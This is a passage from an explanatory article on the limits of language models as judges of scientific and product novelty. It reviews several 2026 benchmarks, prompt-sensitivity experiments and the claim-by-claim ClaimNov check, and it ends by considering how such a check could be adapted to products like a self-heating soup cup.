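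The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre, of the University of Copenhagen, said a team there had been working on the same system for four years. The team had not published its findings but had regularly used Claude in the research and given it important results. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' inputs, and that its biologists could not access them. Both accounts appear in Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden*. Mestre said the system was not new, and that the main issue was whether Claude had reached it by its own reasoning or with some guidance from the team's work.

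The dispute is about both whether the Copenhagen work influenced Claude or the people directing it and whether the system was new. The public statements don't settle the first question. On the second, if Mestre's account is right, the system was new to the published record but not to everyone, even if Claude found it without help. No literature search could have revealed that others already knew of it, so Anthropic's reply that it knew of no published description is easier to defend than the word "novel" in its headline.

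Such claims are even harder to get right for products and patents. The studies above tested research ideas, mostly about AI, so their error rates don't apply to a soup cup. A search of scientific papers would probably miss a self-heating can that a supermarket stopped selling years ago. Patents often describe familiar objects in unfamiliar terms, so a keyword search can miss them for the same reason it misses a "resonance graph". Patent law also treats novelty and obviousness as separate questions, which a model may confuse. An invention lacks novelty if a single earlier disclosure contains all its elements, but a new combination of elements from several documents may still be unpatentable because it is obvious.

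A designer can ask the model to list the closest earlier source for each element of the concept, and to state which databases it searched and up to what date. Even a thorough patent search can miss a competitor's recent application for the same design, because patent offices generally keep an application secret for 18 months after its first filing.

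## Automated checks of novelty

Some systems generate thousands of research ideas, far more than experts can compare with the literature. Many of these systems therefore use a language model to judge novelty. Usually, a program turns each idea into search queries and retrieves the most similar papers. The model then compares the idea with their titles and abstracts, and accepts, rejects or scores it.

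Liu and colleagues surveyed automated novelty checks and found some that reject an idea after one close match, some in which the judge relies on memory alone, and some that only pick the most novel of several candidates. In *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated research ideas, 70% of the novelty score is based on the idea's similarity to papers on Semantic Scholar and 30% on a model's own estimate. Unusual wording might raise the similarity-based part of the score, much as it distorts embedding distance.

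### Good reasons, wrong scores

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) compares models' judgments of novelty with those of human reviewers. Its benchmark, RINoBench, comes from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR reviewers scored each paper's novelty. Schopf and Färber kept the papers whose reviewers differed by at most one point, and converted the scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A language model condensed each paper into a short idea and merged the reviewers' comments into one explanation. The benchmark contains 1,381 ideas, each with about 25 related papers. Seven models scored 277 of these ideas and explained their scores.

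GPT-5's explanations contained 86% to 90% of the reviewers' arguments, but the scores it assigned were inaccurate. The main measure was F1, which for a given score is twice the number of times the model used it correctly, divided by the number of times the model used it plus the number of ideas for which it was correct. GPT-5's F1, averaged over the five scores and multiplied by 100, was 17.2, the best of the seven models. Picking scores at random would get about 18.5, given how many test ideas had each score.

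The models mostly answered 3 or 4. None correctly gave a 1, although only 15 test ideas deserved that score. GPT-5 was off by 0.93 points on average, more than the 0.86 for a program that always answered 3.

Schopf and Färber conclude that the models reason much as reviewers do but fail to turn their reasoning into accurate scores. However, GPT-5 gave roughly two arguments about earlier work for every one in the reviewers' explanation. That many arguments are likely to include the reviewers' main objection, even if the model didn't identify it as the main one.

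Newer models did no better. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 17.1. Schopf and colleagues suspected that a judge's internal state contains a better verdict than the one it writes. They paused nine open models at the end of their reasoning and gave each model's internal state to a simple classifier trained on other ideas from the benchmark. The model then wrote its answer to fit the classifier's verdict.

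This raised F1 to between 20.0 and 25.2, with fewer answers in the middle of the scale. The gain is small, and probably little of it comes from the reasoning. A classifier that used the internal state at the first token of the reasoning already averaged an F1 of about 20.0 across the nine models, compared with 22.3 at the last token. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which companies don't provide for their strongest models.

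Reviewers' scores are an imperfect standard too. ICLR's form asked about novelty and significance together, and Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found that the novelty scores largely followed a paper's overall quality. They took 200 papers on which reviewers strongly agreed, half rated high for technical novelty and half rated low. The ratings of one judge, RAG-Novelty, correlated with the reviewers' scores at 0.69. But the correlation was 0.68 when the judge received summaries of work related to some other paper, and it disappeared among accepted papers, so the ratings apparently reflected how good the title and abstract sounded.

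### Judges that prefer generated questions

Bao and colleagues found that model judges favour hypotheses written by models. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found a similar preference when models judged research questions. They used language models to reconstruct 1,434 questions that recent computer science papers had addressed. Other models read the earlier papers behind each question and proposed five questions of their own.

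In 50 cases, two experts and two model judges decided whether GPT-5.5's best question or the authors' question was less obvious. The experts didn't know which question was whose.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Second expert | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

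The two experts agreed in only 60% of cases, so the exact numbers mean little, but both leaned the opposite way from the models. They found many of the generated questions narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Embedding distance did not reveal this problem, because by that measure the authors' questions were closer to those papers than the generated ones were. Comparing five generated questions with one from the authors also favours the generator, since the judge only has to like one of the five.

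A developer who uses such a judge to choose among generated ideas could therefore select those that fluently describe a gap in the literature, whether or not they are original.

### How the prompt changes the verdict

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested whether a judge gives the same verdict when someone rewords the request. They had Claude Opus 4.6 extract the passages in which reviewers of ICLR 2026 submissions praised or disputed a paper's originality. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47.

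They labelled a paper novel if it was accepted, its rating was in the top tenth of its research area, most reviewers praised its originality, and none disputed it. For the less novel group they reversed the conditions, taking rejected papers from the bottom tenth. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. A model removed experimental results from the abstracts so that the judges would see only the ideas.

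Sternlicht and colleagues also needed generated ideas, since novelty judges usually assess those. They deliberately chose a weak generator. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by then more than a year old, received only the name of a research area and wrote one idea in a single attempt, without access to the literature. They assumed that each of its 154 ideas was less novel than the accepted paper it was paired with. To check this assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing the sources. The professor judged the human idea more novel in all 30, including 25 in which Opus 4.6 had chosen the generated idea or declared a tie.

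Six models acted as judges. For single ideas, they answered three times whether the idea was novel enough for a leading conference, and the majority answer counted. For pairs, they answered three times with the ideas in each order, and an even split counted as a tie.

The standard prompt described what counts as novel and warned against crediting trivial combinations. Three shorter prompts only asked for a choice. One told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was novel. Another asked the same question without mentioning reviewers. The last told the judge that reviewers had found one idea more novel than the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on pairs with a generated idea. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so guessing would score 50%.

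| Judge | Standard prompt | Reviewers found one novel | Which is novel? | Reviewers found one more novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1 | 95.5 | 77.0 | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6 | 82.5 | 60.1 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 94.8 | 45.8 | 62.7 |

Mentioning the reviewers in the prompt affected GPT-5.4 most. With ties counted as errors, its accuracy was 93.5% when the prompt mentioned them and 40.9% when it didn't, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. The edit affected other judges less, and on pairs of human ideas it changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about seven points. But it changed Opus 4.6's accuracy by 21 points on the human pairs, so a judge that looks stable on one kind of idea may not be stable on another.

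The prompts set slightly different tasks, since predicting what reviewers thought isn't the same as judging novelty. A judge told that only one idea impressed reviewers can look for the one that resembles a real conference paper, which is always the right answer in these pairs. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in one plain format and the effects went in the same direction, so writing style alone doesn't explain them. The judge could still have detected that the generated ideas were vaguer. The high scores in the table's second column may therefore overstate how well the judges recognise novelty.

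For single ideas, removing the warning about trivial combinations raised GPT-5.4's F1 as a judge of human ideas from 66.6 to 76.6 but lowered Opus 4.6's from 80.5 to 73.9.

The accuracy results depend partly on the use of a weak generator. Opus 4.6 made far more errors when GPT-5.4 supplied the generated ideas, but some of the choices counted as errors may have been correct because the generated idea was more novel. The evidence of instability doesn't depend on the labels, because a judge that reverses its choice on the same pair is inconsistent whichever idea is more novel.

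Developers often use language models as judges to compare two idea generators, a task with no correct answers. Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models in the same family and found that changing the judge's prompt altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. With Sonnet 4.5 as judge, Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 in 38% to 67% of pairs, depending on the prompt. A claim that a new system produces more novel ideas could likewise depend on how the judge's prompt is worded.

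### What retrieval and longer reasoning add

Giving the judges five related abstracts helped little. On pairs, only some judges improved, and the largest clear gain was 16 points. Reducing reasoning effort from high to low usually made little difference and sometimes helped.

Better search didn't solve the problem either. A newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, could search the web without limit before judging each idea. Its F1 was 78, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much. Two purpose-built checks, including the one from the second version of the AI Scientist, scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt.

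Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which retrieval had changed a correct verdict from GPT-5.4 into a wrong one. In some, the model matched each part of a new idea to a different paper and judged the idea not novel because it directly combined known ingredients. Reviewers had praised one of these ideas for its combination. A single closely related paper could also lead the model to reject a new idea, much as such a paper contributes to the reporting gap, in which models make open questions sound partly answered.

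In other cases, the retrieved papers made an old idea look new. One generated idea was a system that would learn representations of taste and smell from images, language and molecular structure. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 described it as a broad composition of known components. When given five retrieved papers, none of which covered the whole idea, it labelled the idea novel. Its instructions were to judge novelty relative to the papers supplied, which probably encouraged this mistake.

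Retrieval can still be useful despite these results, and it should help most when the judge has to name a specific predecessor and compare it with the idea part by part. Most of the generated ideas were generic combinations that a judge could recognise from memory. Catching a disguised copy of a particular paper is a different task, and Gupta and Pruthi had found that models were much better at it when given the source.

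### How ClaimNov works

ClaimNov, the claim-by-claim check that Liu and colleagues proposed, makes this kind of comparison in five steps.

1. **Extract the claims.** GPT-4o-mini lists the proposal's main contributions, usually two or three. It labels each as a problem, a method, a resource (such as a dataset) or a result. It has already done the same for every earlier paper on the list.
2. **Retrieve matches.** For each claim, a program uses embeddings to find the nearest earlier claims of the same type, with at most one from each paper. It takes ten matches from a short list of papers and up to 40 from a long one.
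3. **Score the coverage.** GPT-4o-mini rates how fully each match covers the claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered). The program converts these ratings to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
4. **Combine the scores.** The program gives most weight to the best match and progressively less to the others, then combines the claims into a score for the proposal.
5. **Decide.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the claims, matches, ratings and abstracts. It should reject the proposal only if one earlier paper addresses the same core problem with the same core approach, and it has to name that paper.

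For the fourth step, let $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_k$ be the converted ratings for a claim's matches, from highest to lowest. The coverage $a$ and novelty $\nu$ of the claim are

$$a = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha^{i-1} e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha^{i-1}}, \qquad \nu = 1 - a.$$

The discount $\alpha$ is 0.5, so each match counts half as much as the one before it. Suppose a claim has three matches with ratings of 5, 3 and 2, which convert to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Then

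$$a = \frac{1 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.5 + 0.25 \cdot 0.25}{1 + 0.5 + 0.25} = \frac{1.3125}{1.75} = 0.75,$$

and the claim's novelty is 0.25. An ordinary average would give a coverage of only 0.58, because it would let the weaker matches count as much as the best one.

Even with the discount, the formula gives too little weight to a single exact predecessor. If one of ten matches covers the claim fully and the other nine are unrelated, coverage is about 0.5, so an already published claim looks half new. Liu and colleagues found no good cut-off for accepting or rejecting proposals by score alone, so the last step uses a judge with access to the individual matches.

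The score for the whole proposal is a weighted average. A problem claim has a weight of 0.4, a result 0.3, a method 0.2 and a resource 0.1. If the claim above is a method and the proposal also contains a problem claim with a novelty of 0.75, the proposal scores

$$N = \frac{0.2 \cdot 0.25 + 0.4 \cdot 0.75}{0.2 + 0.4} \approx 0.58.$$

### Disguised papers and later discoveries

To test ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 disguise each of 100 papers in four ways. The papers had appeared after March 2026, too late to be in the judge's training data. The mildest version only changed "we did" to "we propose". The second paraphrased everything. The third gave the work a new motivation, reordered its contributions and removed the method's name. The fourth started from a different problem, so that a hurried reader would take it for unrelated work. At most 2% of a disguise's six-word sequences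 could appear in the original abstract. For the third and fourth versions, Sonnet 4.6 also had to confirm that the core contribution was unchanged.

Five papers lacked a usable list of related work, which left 380 disguises. Each list contained the original and up to 19 earlier papers. A good check should reject a disguise when the original is on the list and accept it when the researchers take the original off. It should also accept the 400 later-published ideas on which Liu and colleagues had tested the existing checks. A further test added one contribution from an earlier paper to each of 100 of those ideas. A check should accept these too, because they still contained something new.

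| Check | Disguises rejected | Rejected without the original | Later-published ideas rejected | Mixed proposals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 (97%) | 18 | 1.5% | 91 of 100 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 of 380 (97%) | 31 | 3.8% | 76 of 100 |
| ClaimNov's judge with eight nearest abstracts | 373 of 380 (98%) | 57 | 11.8% | 68 of 100 |

In the last row, the same judge read only the nearest abstracts, without the separate claims. It caught slightly more copies but rejected far more new ideas. Many of the test ideas came from the same few papers, and once Liu and colleagues allowed for this, ClaimNov's lead over CoI-Agent's check on whole proposals could have been due to chance. ClaimNov did keep clearly more of the mixed proposals.

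ClaimNov performed much worse on old ideas that nobody had deliberately disguised. It rejected only 18% of 407 generated ideas that Claude Opus 4.6 had judged to be already in an earlier paper, while the judge that read abstracts rejected 55%. Claude's labels are uncertain, but human annotators checked 15 of the ideas and agreed that nine had already been done. A version of ClaimNov with ten matches per claim rejected one of those nine, and the judge that read abstracts rejected seven.

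The detection rate affects how far a pass can be trusted. If half of all ideas have a close predecessor and the check detects 97% of those, about 3% of the ideas that pass still have one, compared with about 45% if it detects only 18%. Generated ideas are probably more like those in the second test than those in the first, since a model that repeats earlier work rarely restates one paper's whole contribution.

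The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Annotators examined 45 of the later-published ideas and found that 17 had already appeared in earlier papers. ClaimNov had accepted all 17. Its false-alarm rate is therefore low partly because it rarely rejects anything other than a near copy.

Finding the right paper will also be harder outside the test. Lengthening the lists from 20 papers to about 200 cut detection of the hardest disguises from 35 out of 40 to 28.

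In this experiment, Sonnet 4.6 wrote the disguises, generated the ideas and gave the final verdicts, while Opus 4.6, a model from the same family, labelled the later-published ideas. A judge may find it easier to recognise the content of text written by the same model. Some checks reduce this concern. With labels from GPT-5, the false-alarm rate was 1.3%, and two open models from other companies, used as judges, also raised fewer false alarms when they read the claims instead of abstracts. But those two judges caught only 83% and 88% of the disguises. The entire test concerned AI research, so it provides no direct evidence about product ideas.

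### What a check for products would need

For a soup cup, the four types of claim would have to change, perhaps to function, working principle, construction and intended use. The self-heating cup would then have claims such as "heats soup without mains power", "uses the reaction of quicklime with water" and "starts when the customer presses the base". A search might find the first two in an old food can but no match for the third. The designer would learn that the heating method is old and that any novelty lies in how the customer starts it.

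ClaimNov's weights would also need to change for products. It gives a method half the weight of a problem, which suits its developers' view of AI research. In a product, a low weight on the working principle would let a variant appear new just because it serves an unusual group of users. A designer who wants new principles should give the working principle the highest weight, while one refining an existing cup may care more about construction.

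Building the list of earlier products is the harder task. Research papers have abstracts that state their contributions, but a shop listing may show only a photograph and a price, without explaining how the product works. The check would need to combine patents with catalogues, manuals, repair guides and pictures, including those of products no longer on sale. It would also need dates to establish which product came first.

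Developers could test such a system by disguising real products, as Liu and colleagues disguised papers. The disguised products should include discontinued ones and devices whose patents use unfamiliar terms. Developers would also need ideas known to be new, which are harder to collect because a patent application published after the cut-off date may describe a device that was already on sale or appeared in another company's earlier application. Engineers and people in the trade would have to check a sample by hand, including some of the ideas the system accepted.

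Some practices leave no record to search. A market trader may have kept soup hot for years by standing the pot on a heated brick, without writing about the method or selling it. Asking a few traders could reveal the practice when searching a larger database would not.
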